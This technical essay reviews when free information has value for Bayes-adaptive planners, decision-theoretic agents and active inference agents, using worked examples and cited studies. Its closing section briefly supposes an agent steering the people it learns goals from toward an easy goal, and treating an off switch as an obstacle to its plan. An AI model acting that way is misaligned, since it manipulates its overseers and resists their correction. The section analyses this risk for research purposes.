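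Σ P(o) V_{k−1}(belief after o) − V_{k−1}(present belief), with the sum running over the results o.

The value of information from the first of three pulls is 0.117, as found earlier. This value is never negative in a BAMDP, because the agent can always follow a plan that ignores the result. The planner may still avoid an informative action, but only because of the reward the action gives or the physical state it leads to. Unlike active inference, Bellman's equation assigns no value to information for its own sake.

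In a general BAMDP, the new physical state is itself the observation, so there is no simple way to subtract the value of arriving there without having learned anything. Strauss, Sotirakis and colleagues (2026), in *Cheap Retrieval and Observation Credit Assignment from One Quantity*, handle this by masking part of the agent's history and comparing the value of the action the agent would choose from the masked history with the value of the action it would choose from the fuller history. Their example is a robot that must look at how some cables are connected before it unplugs them, and needs that memory hundreds of steps later. They propose to credit the early look directly by using the value of information as a lower bound in the Bellman target, but have not yet tested this algorithm.

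Ambrogioni (2021), in *Knowledge Is Reward*, splits the whole value of a BAMDP into two parts. He starts from the "cross-value", the expected return in world w of the policy that would be optimal in another world w′. Drawing both worlds independently from the present belief b and averaging gives

V_current(s, b) = E[cross-value of w′ in w].

V_current(s, b) is the value of sampling one world, acting as if it were the real one and never learning again. The rest of the optimal value, V\*(s, b) − V_current(s, b), is the value of future information. It can't be negative, and it can't exceed the gap between V_current and the return of an agent that knew the true world. Because V_current assumes no further learning, a learning algorithm can compute it from ordinary MDPs and reward the agent as soon as something it learns increases V_current.

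The remainder isn't quite Howard's value. With a single pull left, the agent has no later choice to improve. The best choice gives 0.55, while an agent that acted on a sampled θ would take the uncertain arm 45% of the time and average 0.5275. The decomposition counts the 0.0225 difference as "future information", but it is really the reward lost by acting on a random guess instead of on the agent's whole belief.

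### When looking changes the situation

Suppose the safe 0.55 is an offer from another player to buy the agent's one pull of the uncertain arm. The buyer enjoys playing, so he values the pull at 0.10 more than its expected payoff. If he sees the agent watch the arm first, he can infer that it will sell only after a failure, when the pull is worth about 0.43 to him. He then withdraws the offer, leaving the agent with a pull whose expected payoff is 1/2. A public look therefore lowers the agent's expected payoff by 0.05, while a secret look would raise it by 0.058.

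London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) credits the economist Jack Hirshleifer with showing in 1971 that acquiring information can be harmful because of how other people respond. It also cites earlier work by Skyrms on games, where an agent's actions can change the probabilities of the relevant states.

Refusing to look in public is rational and consistent with expected utility theory. Looking would be harmless only if the offer stayed open. A Bayes-adaptive planner with a good model of the buyer would include his reaction in the transition rule and decline to look, as it would decline any other action with a bad result.

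The right choice is harder to determine when an agent's action is evidence about something it does not affect. In Newcomb's problem, an opaque box contains $1,000,000 if a psychological test predicted that the agent would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The agent may take only the opaque box, or also take a transparent box containing $1,000. Evidential decision theory evaluates each action by the payoff the agent would expect if it learned that it had taken that action. If the test is right 90% of the time, the expected payoff is $900,000 for taking only the opaque box and $101,000 for taking both.

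Skyrms adds the offer of a free peek into the opaque box and tells the agent that the test is just as accurate for people who receive this offer. Once the evidential agent has seen inside, taking both boxes gives it $1,000 more whatever it saw, so it will take both. It can predict this, so it expects only $101,000 if it peeks. It should refuse, and would even pay up to $799,000 to avoid peeking. Causal decision theory evaluates an action only by its effects. A causal agent takes both boxes with or without the peek, so peeking doesn't change its payoff.

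A causal theorist can object that the money is already in the box or not, so paying to remain ignorant of that fact is absurd. A defender of the evidential theory can answer that agents who refuse the peek and take one box leave with far more on average. This repeats the original dispute about Newcomb's problem, so the peek is unlikely to persuade anyone who has already taken a side. The issue does not arise in a BAMDP, which treats the agent's action as a free choice that carries no information about w.

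### A future self that the agent distrusts

Now suppose the agent predicts that it will read the result backwards. After a success, it will lower its estimate of the uncertain arm to 1/3 and take the safe 0.55. After a failure, it will raise its estimate to 2/3 and take the uncertain arm, whose expected payoff in that case is only 1/3 under the agent's current beliefs. Its overall expected payoff is 1/2 × 0.55 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 0.442, so the free look is worth 0.442 − 0.55 = −0.108.

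In Skyrms's version, a captor is about to put a "mindworm" into the agent's brain that will make it update on the denial of whatever the experiment shows. An agent doesn't have to distrust its future self completely to refuse to look. If the chance of a backward reading is q, looking is worth 0.058 − 0.167q, which is negative once q exceeds 35%. A screen that reversed the result that often would also make looking worthless, but a worse screen would do no harm to an agent that knew about it and could correct for it. The distrusted future self is dangerous because it won't make that correction.

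The economist Robert Strotz studied a similar conflict in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). His planners change how they weigh present against future pleasures, so a plan that looks best today will not look best tomorrow. Some do not notice the problem and keep abandoning their plans. Others bind themselves in advance, as Ulysses did at the mast. A planner who can't do that should pick the best of the plans he will actually follow.

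An agent that misreads evidence can respond in the same ways. If it is naive, it looks because it expects to gain 0.058, but it loses 0.108 on average. If it is sophisticated but can't commit in advance to how it will act, it refuses to look and keeps its 0.55. If it can commit to taking the uncertain arm after a success and the safe arm after a failure, it should look, because the information is again worth 0.058.

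Refusal is therefore rational for the agent as it is now, but fixing the fault in how it will update would be better than staying ignorant. An agent that knows it will read results backwards can correct for this if it still has that knowledge, and still acts on it, when the result arrives, so the example needs something to interfere in the meantime, such as the mindworm. A standard Bayes-adaptive planner can't represent such interference, because its model of its own future includes only correct updates.

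Smaller updating errors can also make information harmful. In *Blackwell-Monotone Updating Rules*, Whitmeyer (2026) considers a person who thinks two states are equally likely. Acting gains 20 in the good state and loses 30 in the bad one, so it is worthwhile only if the probability of the good state is above 3/5. A signal raises the correct probability to 9/16, which is too low to justify acting, but someone who overreacts may raise it to 5/8 and act. The signal appears eight times out of nine, so that person's expected loss is about 1.67. Someone who saw no signal would not act and would lose nothing.

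A person who underreacts, stopping between the prior and the correct posterior, is never worse off with some information than with none. But more information can still be worse for them than less. Suppose they move only halfway from the prior to the correct posterior. In Whitmeyer's example, a coarse signal leads to correct probabilities of 0 or 3/4, and the person acts at 3/4, for an expected gain of 5. A finer signal splits the 3/4 into 5/8 and 7/8. The person now fails to act at 5/8, although acting would still be worthwhile, and the expected gain falls to about 4.58.

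Whitmeyer considers updating rules that distort the correct posterior in the same way whatever the experiment was, and proves that Bayes' rule is the only one under which a more informative experiment never does harm and always helps in some decision. Here, the correct posterior is the standard for evaluating choices. If the agent's own distorted beliefs are the standard instead, some information is always at least as good as none, because the agent always thinks it chose well. The backward reader would also be satisfied with its choice after looking, but the decision whether to look depends on the beliefs it holds beforehand.

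### When the agent can't tell what it has learned

An agent that updates correctly may still have reason not to look if its observations are inexact. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, adapt an example from the philosopher Timothy Williamson. A clock face has no markings, and its single hand points in one of 60 directions, all equally likely. A glance tells the agent where the hand is to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the agent learns only that it is at 52, 53 or 54.

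Before the glance, someone offers the agent two bets at 60 cents each, one paying a dollar if the hand's position is odd and the other paying a dollar if it is even. Each has an expected loss of 10 cents, so the agent should buy neither. If it looks when the hand is at 53, two of the three positions it still considers possible are even, so it buys the bet on even and loses 60 cents. The same thing happens at every position, because both neighbors of an odd position are even and both neighbors of an even position are odd. The agent knows this in advance, so it should refuse to look.

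The martingale property holds here, because the agent's probability for odd is 1/2 now and will be 1/3 or 2/3 with equal chances. Trust fails, because the agent knows that its probability will be 2/3 only when the position is even. The backward reader's later estimates also average 1/2 and also move away from the truth. An agent that checks only whether its later estimates average to its current one would miss both problems.

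One objection is that people can always tell what their evidence is. An agent that knew it had learned "52, 53 or 54" could infer that the hand was at 53, since no other position gives that evidence. Ahmed and Salow reply that a glance can't plausibly reveal so much, and that a theorem isn't a platitude if it depends on whether people can always tell what their evidence is. Another objection is that a glance would leave the agent most confident in the middle position. Ahmed and Salow concede that enough confidence would remove the problem, but the example still works, with suitably priced bets, as long as each neighboring position keeps a probability above 1/4.

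If inexact evidence really works like this, the agent is right to refuse the information. The example then counts against the assumption that an agent always knows exactly what it observed, not against expected utility. BAMDPs make that assumption, since the agent records each observation exactly in its history.

### Agents that care about risk

Lara Buchak's risk-weighted theory lets a rational agent give extra weight to bad outcomes. The value of a gamble is its lowest payoff plus each possible improvement, weighted by r(p) instead of p, where p is the probability of getting at least that much. If r(p) = p² and the safe payoff is lowered to 0.40, the agent values the uncertain arm at (1/2)² = 0.25, so it takes the safe arm when it can't look first.

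After a success, the agent would value the uncertain arm at (2/3)² = 0.444 and switch to it. After a failure, it would stay with the safe arm. Before the look, this plan offers at least 0.40 with probability 5/6 and 1 with probability 1/3, so the agent values it at 0.40 × (5/6)² + 0.60 × (1/3)² = 0.344. The free look is worth 0.344 − 0.40 = −0.056 to this agent. An agent that maximized expected utility would gain 0.033 from it.

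The two values conflict because the agent assesses risk over the whole gamble. Before looking, it compares a sure 0.40 with a plan that leaves it with nothing one time in six. Once it has seen a success, the comparison no longer includes the sure 0.40 that the plan would have given it after a failure. Ahmed and Salow make the same point with the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between lotteries in which many people violate expected utility. There is some free information that anyone with those preferences should not want before at least one of the two choices.

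Critics regard this as a defect because a bookmaker could exploit it by charging the agent up to 0.05 not to reveal the result. Defenders reply that such bookmakers hardly exist, or that rationality applies to an agent's choices at each moment, not to the whole series. They can also deny that free evidence is obviously good. Evidence that doesn't settle a question may mislead, and a risk-averse agent might reasonably dislike the risk of being misled.

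Buchak has suggested that refusing evidence may be epistemically irrational even where it is practically rational. Ahmed and Salow report that Campbell-Moore and Salow reject this compromise because it isn't available to anyone who accepts risk avoidance as rational. The refusal follows from the risk-weighting rule, so the question is whether that rule is acceptable. There are serious arguments for and against the independence axiom of expected utility, which rules out such preferences, and Ahmed and Salow leave the matter open. Still, a designer who wants an agent that never gives up resources to avoid information has a practical reason to avoid risk weighting.

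### Agents with imprecise probabilities

Sometimes the evidence doesn't single out one probability distribution, and the agent works with a set of them. A cautious rule called Γ-maximin ranks each option by its lowest expected value over the set. Iskandar proves that free information has a value of at least zero under this rule if the agent's policies include ignoring the signal. If the agent must act on the signal, the value can be negative.

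In his example, a signal and a hidden state are each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The agent's set contains a distribution under which they always match, one under which they always differ, and all mixtures of the two. Action 1 yields 1 if the signal and state match and −1 if they differ, while action 0 always yields 0. Without the signal, the agent takes action 0 and is sure of getting 0. If it must take different actions after the two signals, it takes action 1 half the time and, in the worst case, loses 1 whenever it does. The signal is then worth −1/2.

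Even when nothing external forces the agent to use the signal, its own decision rule can prevent it from ignoring the signal. Suppose the same agent can pay 0.40 for a bet that returns 1 if the hidden state is 1. Under every distribution in the set, the state is 1 with probability 1/2, so the bet has an expected gain of 0.10. After either signal, the probability that the state is 1 could be anything from 0 to 1. The lowest expected value of the bet is now −0.40, so the agent turns it down. By the standard it used before seeing the signal, the agent would have been better off not seeing it.

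Statisticians call this widening of the set "dilation". Bradley and Steele discussed such sequential cases in 2016, and Iskandar presents his theorem as the single-decision counterpart. He adds that the people who decide which medical studies to fund can always choose not to act on an inconclusive result, so the negative value need not arise for them. This is reasonable if they can settle their policy before the study, but it helps less if they will reconsider afterwards with a wider set of probabilities.

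An imprecise agent's refusal can be defended as honest, because the agent doesn't know how the signal relates to the state and adopting a single prior would imply that it does. A critic can answer that giving up a guaranteed gain because of a signal that was certain to be unhelpful is a poor way to be cautious. But the example counts more against Γ-maximin than against imprecise probabilities in general. Ahmed and Salow note that other decision rules for such probabilities keep the independence axiom and may preserve a weak version of Good's theorem.

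Imprecision also makes the value of harmless information hard to determine. Iskandar reanalyzed a standard model of treatment for chemotherapy side effects. Perfect information was worth about £329 per patient under the reference distribution, but between £84 and £514 across the distributions he treated as admissible.

### Priors that do not add up over infinite cases

Good's proof also uses the equation P(w) = Σ P(w, o), which can fail when there are infinitely many observations. Most probability theory assumes countable additivity, which means that the probability that one of an infinite list of exclusive events occurs is the sum of their separate probabilities. Some theorists, including Bruno de Finetti, require this only for finite lists. London and Mohseni credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld (2008) with showing that Good's theorem can fail under this weaker requirement.

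For example, suppose a fair coin decides how someone draws a positive whole number n. After heads, n has probability 1/2ⁿ. After tails, every number is equally likely, so each has probability zero even though one of them must come up. Whatever number the agent sees had a positive probability under heads and none under tails, so seeing it makes the agent certain of heads. Before it looks, the agent gives heads a probability of 1/2 but is already certain that looking will make it certain of heads.

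Suppose a bet on heads costs 0.60 and pays 1. The agent now gives heads a probability of 1/2, so it refuses the bet. If it sees the number, it will accept the bet no matter which number it sees, and by its present belief it will lose 0.10 on average. Looking is therefore worth −0.10. Even the martingale property fails, since the agent's probability of heads is certain to rise from 1/2 to 1 if it looks.

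Supporters of countable additivity see this as a good reason to keep it. Opponents can reply that a uniform distribution over all whole numbers is a sensible way to express complete ignorance, and that the agent is right to avoid an observation that it knows will distort its beliefs. This matters little in practice for an agent with finitely many possible observations, because finite sums always work. It matters more for statisticians who use improper priors, whose total probability is infinite and which London and Mohseni also list among the failures.

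### Choosing a plan instead of looking

Ahmed and Salow propose a weaker principle that their counterexamples don't refute. A rational agent should make its action depend on the true answer to a question whenever doing so has no downside. It can do this without learning the answer, by choosing a plan such as "bet on odd if the position is odd and on even if it is even" and letting a machine carry it out.

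The proof is simpler than Good's. The available plans include those that choose the same action whatever the answer is, so letting the agent choose among plans adds options and removes none. The best option in a larger set is at least as good as the best in a smaller one. This holds for any fixed way of ranking the plans, not only expected utility, and Iskandar uses the same reasoning to prove that information is harmless to an agent whose policies include ignoring it.

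In the clock example, a machine that detected the exact position could place the winning bet every time and make 40 cents. The risk-weighted agent could commit to the safe arm regardless of what it saw and keep its 0.40. The imprecise agent could commit to its bet. Even the evidential agent could peek without losing anything if it could first commit to taking only the opaque box.

Some philosophers think a rational agent can keep to a plan without a machine to bind it. Edward McClennen defends "resolute" choice, in which the agent makes a plan and follows it even if it later prefers something else. A resolute agent with Allais preferences could safely accept free information. But it is hard to explain why the agent should later act against its preferences at that time. If there is no good explanation, an agent that cannot bind itself has to predict what it will do after seeing the information,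 and must sometimes refuse it.

### Learning about one's own values

All these results take the agent's utilities as given. London and Mohseni extend the theory to an agent that is unsure of its own values and can pause to think about them. They model this reflection as splitting an action into more specific versions. For example, an arborist and a baker find a rare orange and see two options, dividing it or fighting over it. On reflection, they notice that the arborist mainly wants the seeds and the baker mainly wants the rind. "Divide the orange" covers several different actions, and giving the seeds to the arborist and the rind to the baker suits them both.

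London and Mohseni prove that, under fairly general conditions, reflection that reveals different versions of an action has a strictly positive expected value. The proof requires the agent's present value for the action to equal the value it expects to give that action after reflection, and the agent must think the versions might differ in value. Suppose the arborist values dividing the orange at 5 and fighting at 4. Reflection might reveal two ways to divide it, worth 8 and 2, which she had been treating as equally likely. Their average is still 5, but she can now choose the one worth 8. Unlike ordinary information, such reflection keeps this advantage in games. In two-player zero-sum games, it is expected to create outcomes better for both players.

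The requirement about present and future values plays the same role as trust in one's later beliefs. It suits someone who is working out more precisely what they already care about, which London and Mohseni distinguish from experiences that change a person's preferences. An agent that expected reflection to corrupt its values would, like the backward reader, have a good reason to refuse it. Whether an agent would also refuse to learn its reward function from someone else depends on whether its own actions can influence what it learns.

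## How does sophisticated active inference treat future beliefs?

For a Bayes-adaptive planner, information has value only because it may lead to better choices. Active inference, developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston and his colleagues, gives agents an objective that also rewards information for its own sake. In a later version called sophisticated inference, agents also work out what they would choose after learning something, a step the standard version omits.

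### Expected free energy

An active inference agent has a model that gives the probability of each hidden state of the world and of each observation in that state. It forms beliefs by minimizing variational free energy, which measures how poorly a belief fits the model and the observations. The belief that minimizes free energy is the Bayesian posterior, but in large problems the agent uses an approximation.

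The agent's goals are also represented as a probability distribution, P(o), which gives high probability to the outcomes it prefers. *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2020) translates rewards into such preferences by making the preferred probability proportional to exp(βr), where r is the reward and β is positive. The logarithm of the preference is then βr minus a constant, so a larger β makes the agent care more about reward.

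Before it acts, the agent scores each plan π by its expected free energy:

G(π) = −Σ Q(o | π) ln P(o) − Σ Q(o | π) D[Q(s | o, π) ‖ Q(s | π)], where both sums run over the observations o.

Q stands for the agent's own predictions, and lower scores are better. The first term is low when the agent expects outcomes it prefers. In the second term, D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's belief about the hidden state s after an observation is from its belief before. The average of D is the expected information gain, measured in nats, a unit based on natural logarithms. Learning how a fair coin landed provides ln 2, or about 0.69 nats.

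*A Concise Mathematical Description of Active Inference in Discrete Time* (2024) proves that the same quantity can be written another way:

G(π) = D[Q(o | π) ‖ P(o)] + Σ Q(s | π) H[P(o | s)], with the sum running over the hidden states s.

The first part, "risk", is the distance between the outcomes the agent predicts and those it prefers. The second part, "ambiguity", uses the entropy H to measure how uncertain the outcome would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. Turning on a light in a dark room reduces ambiguity because what the agent sees then depends more reliably on what is there.

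### Naive and sophisticated agents

In the standard scheme, the agent lists fixed sequences of actions and gives each a probability proportional to exp(−G). The later actions in a sequence stay the same whatever the agent observes. In *Sophisticated Inference* (2020), Friston, Da Costa and colleagues call such an agent naive. It can calculate how much an observation would change its belief, but it doesn't use the changed belief to work out what it would do next.

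A sophisticated agent does. For each action and each possible observation, it works out its new belief, scores the next actions under that belief, and continues to the end of its planning horizon. With b for the present belief and b′ for the belief after action a and observation o, the recursion is

G(b, a) = g(b, a) + Σ P(o | b, a) Σ Q(a′ | b′) G(b′, a′),

where g(b, a) is the expected free energy of the next step alone, and the sums run over the observations o and the next actions a′. The agent predicts its own choices with Q(a′ | b′), which is proportional to exp(−G(b′, a′)). It therefore gives some weight to actions that are not quite the best, while Bellman's equation assumes the best action at every step. Friston and colleagues note the resemblance, but contrast their functions of beliefs with Bellman's functions of states. That contrast does not apply to a BAMDP, whose states already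 include beliefs.

The word "sophistication" comes from economics, where it means having beliefs about one's own or another person's beliefs. *Theory of Mind Using Active Inference* (Pitliya, Çatal and colleagues, 2025) extends the recursion to the beliefs of other agents. *Branching Time Active Inference* (Champion, Da Costa and colleagues, 2021) relates standard active inference to a tree search that passes its scores forward, toward later steps, and sophisticated inference to one that passes them backward, toward the present.

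The tree of possible futures grows quickly, so Friston and colleagues prune it. The agent stops following a branch when the probability of an action or of its outcome falls below a threshold, set to 1/16 in their simulations. In a maze with 64 locations and five actions, a four-move plan has about 10¹⁰ possible paths, but the agent usually evaluated only several hundred, in a few hundred milliseconds on a personal computer. Pruning can make the agent miss unlikely events that matter. If an action has a 5% chance of leading into a trap that causes harm several moves later, the agent stops following that branch before it reaches the harm.

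### The cue-arm task

Friston and colleagues explain the difference with a three-armed bandit. Either the left or the right arm tends to win and the other tends to lose, but the agent doesn't know which. The middle arm pays nothing but reveals the better arm. Once the agent has pulled the left or right arm, it can't switch to the other.

Suppose the agent has two moves. The better arm wins 80% of the time and the worse arm 20%, and the cue always identifies the better arm. A win adds 2 to the log preference, a loss subtracts 2, and the cue adds nothing. An agent that looks only one move ahead gives each outer arm an expected preference of zero and an information gain of 0.19 nats, because one result is weak evidence about which arm is better. The cue also has an expected preference of zero, but its information gain is 0.69 nats. The scores, G, are −0.19 for either outer arm and −0.69 for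 the cue. If the agent chooses with probabilities proportional to exp(−G), it picks the cue 45% of the time.

A sophisticated agent also considers the second move. After the cue, it would know the better arm, whose expected preference is 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 2 = 1.2. If it expects to take the best action then, the cue's total score is −0.69 − 1.20 = −1.89. After an outer arm, it could only pull the same arm again, which has an average preference of zero and yields another 0.13 nats of information, so the outer arm's total is −0.32. With these scores, the agent now picks the cue 71% of the time.

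A Bayes-adaptive planner would solve this task without any reward for information, because it would find the plan "cue, then the arm it indicates". That plan is worth 1.2 in preference alone, compared with zero for choosing an arm immediately. Friston and colleagues write that the task confounds agents based on Bayesian decision theory because every sequence of moves has the same expected payoff, but this holds only for fixed sequences such as "cue, then left", where the agent goes left whatever the cue shows. To solve the task, an agent needs to foresee its later belief, and the information term only adds to the cue's value.

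### A rat in two mazes

For their first simulations, Friston and colleagues turned the task into a T-shaped maze. On each of 32 trials, a simulated rat started in the center and made two moves. One upper arm held a reward (cost −2) and the other a punishment (cost 2), and a cue in the lower arm was right 95% of the time. After the first couple of trials, the reward was always on the left, and the rat kept what it had learned from one trial to the next.

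A sophisticated rat that looked two moves ahead visited the cue confidently until trial 16, when it began going straight to the left arm. A rat that looked only one move ahead also favored the cue, but had a noticeable probability of staying in the center. It switched to the left arm at trial 10, so by this measure it did better than the first rat. A third rat, which looked one move ahead and ignored information, found the cue and the center equally attractive. It learned only when it happened to visit the cue, and spent some trials in the center with no reward.

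The sophisticated rat's advantage appeared when Friston and colleagues gave the cue a penalty of 1. The sophisticated rat still visited the cue and switched to the left arm at trial 12. The rat that looked one move ahead now preferred the center and stayed there, so it avoided punishment but never found the reward.

These results illustrate the method, but each comes from a single run in which the rat always took its most probable action. The experiment also did not include a rat that looked two moves ahead and cared only about reward. Such a rat would have had reason to visit even the unpleasant cue. If the baited arm always gives the reward, following the cue is worth 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 2 = 1.8 on the next move, which outweighs the cue's unpleasantness. The simulations therefore show the benefit of looking further ahead more clearly than the benefit of valuing information.

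The second maze was an 8 × 8 grid in which some locations gave mild shocks. The rat wanted to be near the center. When it already knew where the shocks were and planned up to three moves ahead, it got stuck behind a barrier of shock locations. When it planned four moves ahead, it took the shortest path, even though this meant moving away from the center at times. Since the rat had nothing to learn, this result shows only the effect of search depth.

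Friston and colleagues then removed the rat's knowledge of the shocks and its preference for the center. Over 64 moves, it explored nearly every location. A rat that ignored information returned to its starting point after one move and stayed there. When they restored the preference for the center but not the knowledge, the rat learned enough in four visits of eight moves each to plan the shortest path. It explored mainly the locations around that path.

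In the unknown maze, the rat did not fully forecast its own learning. Its information term depended on counts of the shocks it had experienced at each location, and it updated those counts only after real moves. In Friston and colleagues' recursion, the rat predicts where it will be but not how its map of the shocks will change along the way, so for the map, the information term works more like an exploration bonus. The rat could forecast those changes if its model treated the unknown map as part of the hidden state, as a BAMDP does with unknown transition rules.

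### When the two approaches agree

According to Friston and colleagues, sophisticated inference becomes Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning in the "zero-temperature limit", where β grows without bound. When preferences come from rewards, the preference term of expected free energy grows in proportion to β while the information term does not, so only reward matters in the limit.

Da Costa and colleagues prove a related result for finite-horizon MDPs with known transition probabilities. In the zero-temperature limit, the standard scheme is guaranteed to maximize reward only if the agent plans one step ahead. Over longer horizons, it adds up the scores of all action sequences that start with the same action, including sequences the agent would abandon once it saw where they led. The recursive scheme considers only the actions the agent would choose in each later state. It therefore matches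 backward induction, used earlier to solve the three-pull problem, and is optimal for any finite horizon. If several actions have the same expected reward, the agent chooses one that leaves its future states most uncertain, which Da Costa and colleagues describe as keeping its options open.

The results extend to POMDPs, again with known transition probabilities. The proof also covers Bayes-adaptive problems with finitely many possible worlds, because the unknown transition rule can count as part of the hidden state. It doesn't cover the approximations, such as pruning, that an agent needs in larger problems.

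### Information for its own sake

Away from the limit, the two kinds of agent can disagree even in very small problems. On the last pull of the three-pull problem, the Bayes-optimal policy takes the safe arm, with a reward of 0.55, over the untried arm, with an expected reward of 0.50. But pulling the untried arm is also expected to provide 0.19 nats of information about its success rate. With β = 1, an agent that minimizes expected free energy values the untried arm at 0.50 + 0.19 = 0.69 and pulls it, which lowers its expected reward by 0.05. It takes the safe arm only if β is above about 3.9.

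Friston and colleagues regard it as an advantage that their agent gathers information beyond what its present task requires, and they connect this with curiosity. The rat that explored the maze without a goal had a map it could use if it later acquired a goal. A defender of Bayes-adaptive planning can reply that a planner that expects future tasks should include them in its model, and it will then explore as much as those tasks justify. This is a good answer when the designer knows roughly what the future tasks will be. Otherwise, a general preference for information may be a useful substitute, but it may be too strong or too weak.

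### POMDPs that reward beliefs

In 2010, Araya-López and colleagues introduced the ρ-POMDP, which extends the POMDP with a utility ρ that depends on the agent's belief. A designer can use it to reward certainty directly, but usually has to tune the weight of this reward for each task.

In July 2026, Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Expected Free Energy as Belief-Dependent Utility for ρ-POMDPs*, proved that minimizing expected free energy recursively is equivalent to solving a ρ-POMDP whose extra utility is the expected information gain, with a weight of exactly 1 when information is in nats. The value of making observation k with belief b is

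V(observe k, b) = −c_k + I_k(b) + Σ P(o | b, k) max over a of V(a, b′),

where c_k is the observation's cost, I_k(b) is its expected information gain, and the sum runs over the results o. The value of committing to a final action is just its expected reward.

The proof covers undiscounted, finite-horizon problems in which the agent makes observations and then commits to an answer. Cooper and Velasquez extend it to problems where the agent also moves around, as long as neither moving nor observing changes the hidden part of the state. A CT scan meets this condition, but a biopsy does not because taking the sample changes the tissue. The agent must also know the probabilities in its model, so their results don't cover learning an unknown transition rule.

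The experiments compared an agent that had an information weight of 1 to a planner with the same horizon that counted only reward, and to planners with larger information weights. In Tileworld, the agent scans a grid for a hidden target and then picks a cell. In RockSample, it moves around a grid and checks which rocks are worth collecting. In the inspection task, it tests eight components for faults, and in the symmetric testbed, it guesses which of two states is true.

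| Task | Measure | Information weight of 1 | Reward only | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tileworld, 8 × 8 | success rate | 66.5% | 2.5% | 98.0% (weight 100) |
| RockSample, 7 × 7 with 8 rocks | mean reward | 19.57 | 11.75 | 20.82 (weight 5) |
| RockSample, 11 × 11 with 11 rocks | mean reward | 13.64 | 13.64 | 13.66 (weight 5) |
| Inspection, 8 components | mean reward | −20.60 | −17.85 | −22.82 (weight 5) |
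| Symmetric testbed | mean reward | 0.39 | 0.49 | −0.40 (weight 50) |

In Tileworld, the information term seems to have helped so much because the reward-only planner looked just two steps ahead, which was too few. Each scan tells the agent which half of the grid the target is in, is right 80% of the time and subtracts 1 from the reward. The agent earns 10 for choosing the correct cell and loses 50 for a wrong one. Two scans raise the expected reward from choosing by about 1.5 but subtract 2, so a planner that looks no further has no reason to start scanning. Four scans would raise it by about 5.2 and subtract 4. On a smaller 6 × 6 grid, where two scans are worthwhile, the two agents did about equally well, with success rates of 72.8% and 73.7%. On the larger grid, the agent with a weight of 100 found the target more often than the agent with a weight of 1, but scanned so much that it earned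 less reward.

In the symmetric testbed, the agent gained 1 for a correct guess and lost 1 for a wrong one, with a penalty of 0.1 for each look. The agent with an information weight of 1 looked 5.55 times on average, compared with 3.22 for the reward-only planner. It guessed correctly 97.1% of the time, compared with 90.5%, but the penalties for the extra looks outweighed the gain from better accuracy. Cooper and Velasquez attribute this to the mild penalty for a wrong guess, and they don't recommend their method when gains and losses are about equal. The inspection task had a similar result, even though the penalty for missing a fault was very large. The agent diagnosed 87.9% of components correctly, compared with 73.0% for the reward-only planner, but received less reward.

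Cooper and Velasquez present the fixed weight as a way to avoid tuning. However, a weight of 1 makes one nat worth one unit of reward, so its effect depends on the units of reward. If the testbed's rewards and costs were all ten times larger, a reward-maximizing agent would behave exactly as before, but information would count for a tenth as much. Choosing the units therefore has the same effect as choosing β in the earlier example. In 100 randomly generated two-state problems, Cooper and Velasquez found that a weight of 1 was close to the best for reward in only 9% of cases with a one-step horizon and 32% with a three-step horizon. It may be a reasonable starting point when tuning is impossible, but their evidence does not show that it is generally the right weight.

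### Does expected free energy follow from first principles?

The case for a fixed weight depends on expected free energy being more than a convenient formula. Its supporters often argue that agents must minimize variational free energy, and that an agent planning for an uncertain future must therefore minimize the expected version. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, dispute the second step. Variational free energy can be written as

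F = −Σ Q(s | o) ln P(o | s) + D[Q(s | o) ‖ P(s)], where the sum is over hidden states s.

The first term is small when the agent's belief explains the observation well. The second penalizes moving far from the prior, which discourages the agent from reading too much into its data. Millidge and colleagues extend this quantity to the future by averaging it over the observations the agent expects. The second term then penalizes expected changes in belief, so an agent that minimized the result would avoid information. They show that expected free energy differs from this "free energy of the future" by exactly the expected information gain. The drive to explore comes from that difference, which the usual argument doesn't explain.

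*Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that a true free energy of the future should bound the log probability of future observations under the agent's model, as variational free energy does for present ones. It argues that expected free energy is not such a bound. Millidge and colleagues instead propose the "free energy of the expected future", the divergence between the future an agent predicts and the one it desires. *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference* (2020) defines this divergence over observations, hidden states and the parameters of the agent's model. Minimizing it still rewards gathering information, so the critics object to how expected free energy is derived, not to agents seeking information.

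Friston and colleagues offer two derivations in an appendix. One shows that a generalized free energy is an upper bound on risk if the agent's prior favors plans that lead to states with unambiguous observations. But this prior already favors informative states, and that preference is much of what the derivation is supposed to explain. Friston and colleagues themselves ask what justifies this prior, and turn to physics for a more basic argument.

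That argument concerns systems that settle into a steady state, in which the distribution of their final states no longer depends on where they started. *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) derives expected free energy as an upper bound on how improbable such a system's future states are. The critics asked for this kind of bound, but it holds only for systems that meet the steady-state condition. The appendix also gives a family of steady-state solutions, each with a different weight on ambiguity. A weight of 0 gives an established control method that ignores ambiguity, and a weight of 1 gives expected free energy. The weight depends on how much uncertainty remains about the system's past plan once its final state is known, so reaching a steady state does not by itself make the weight 1. Even if a system in a steady state behaves as though it were curious, it doesn't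 follow that a designer should build an agent that way.

Other researchers have looked for a better foundation, and Cooper and Velasquez describe two attempts. Champion, Bowman and others (2026) relate several versions of expected free energy to one root definition under different assumptions about preferences. De Vries and colleagues (2025) give a derivation that treats planning as variational inference with an added entropy correction. These results show which assumptions produce the formula, but not whether an agent should satisfy them. The recursion over future beliefs works either way, since it can use any score for the next step. If the derivations fail, the information term is an exploration bonus like any other, and a designer has to justify its weight by how well the agent performs.

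## When would the agent steer its own learning or accept correction?

The martingale property means that a Bayesian agent cannot expect to push its belief about a fact in a direction it chooses, but this guarantee does not extend to its goals. If an agent learns what to want from other people, and its actions affect what they tell it, it may be able to pick the goal that is easiest to achieve. Armstrong (2015), in *Motivated Value Selection*, warned that an agent that updates its values in this way is also selecting them.

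The same foresight affects how an agent responds to correction. When someone reaches for the off switch, the agent may treat this as evidence that its plan is bad or as an obstacle to the plan, depending largely on what it still expects to learn and from whom.

### Choosing what to want

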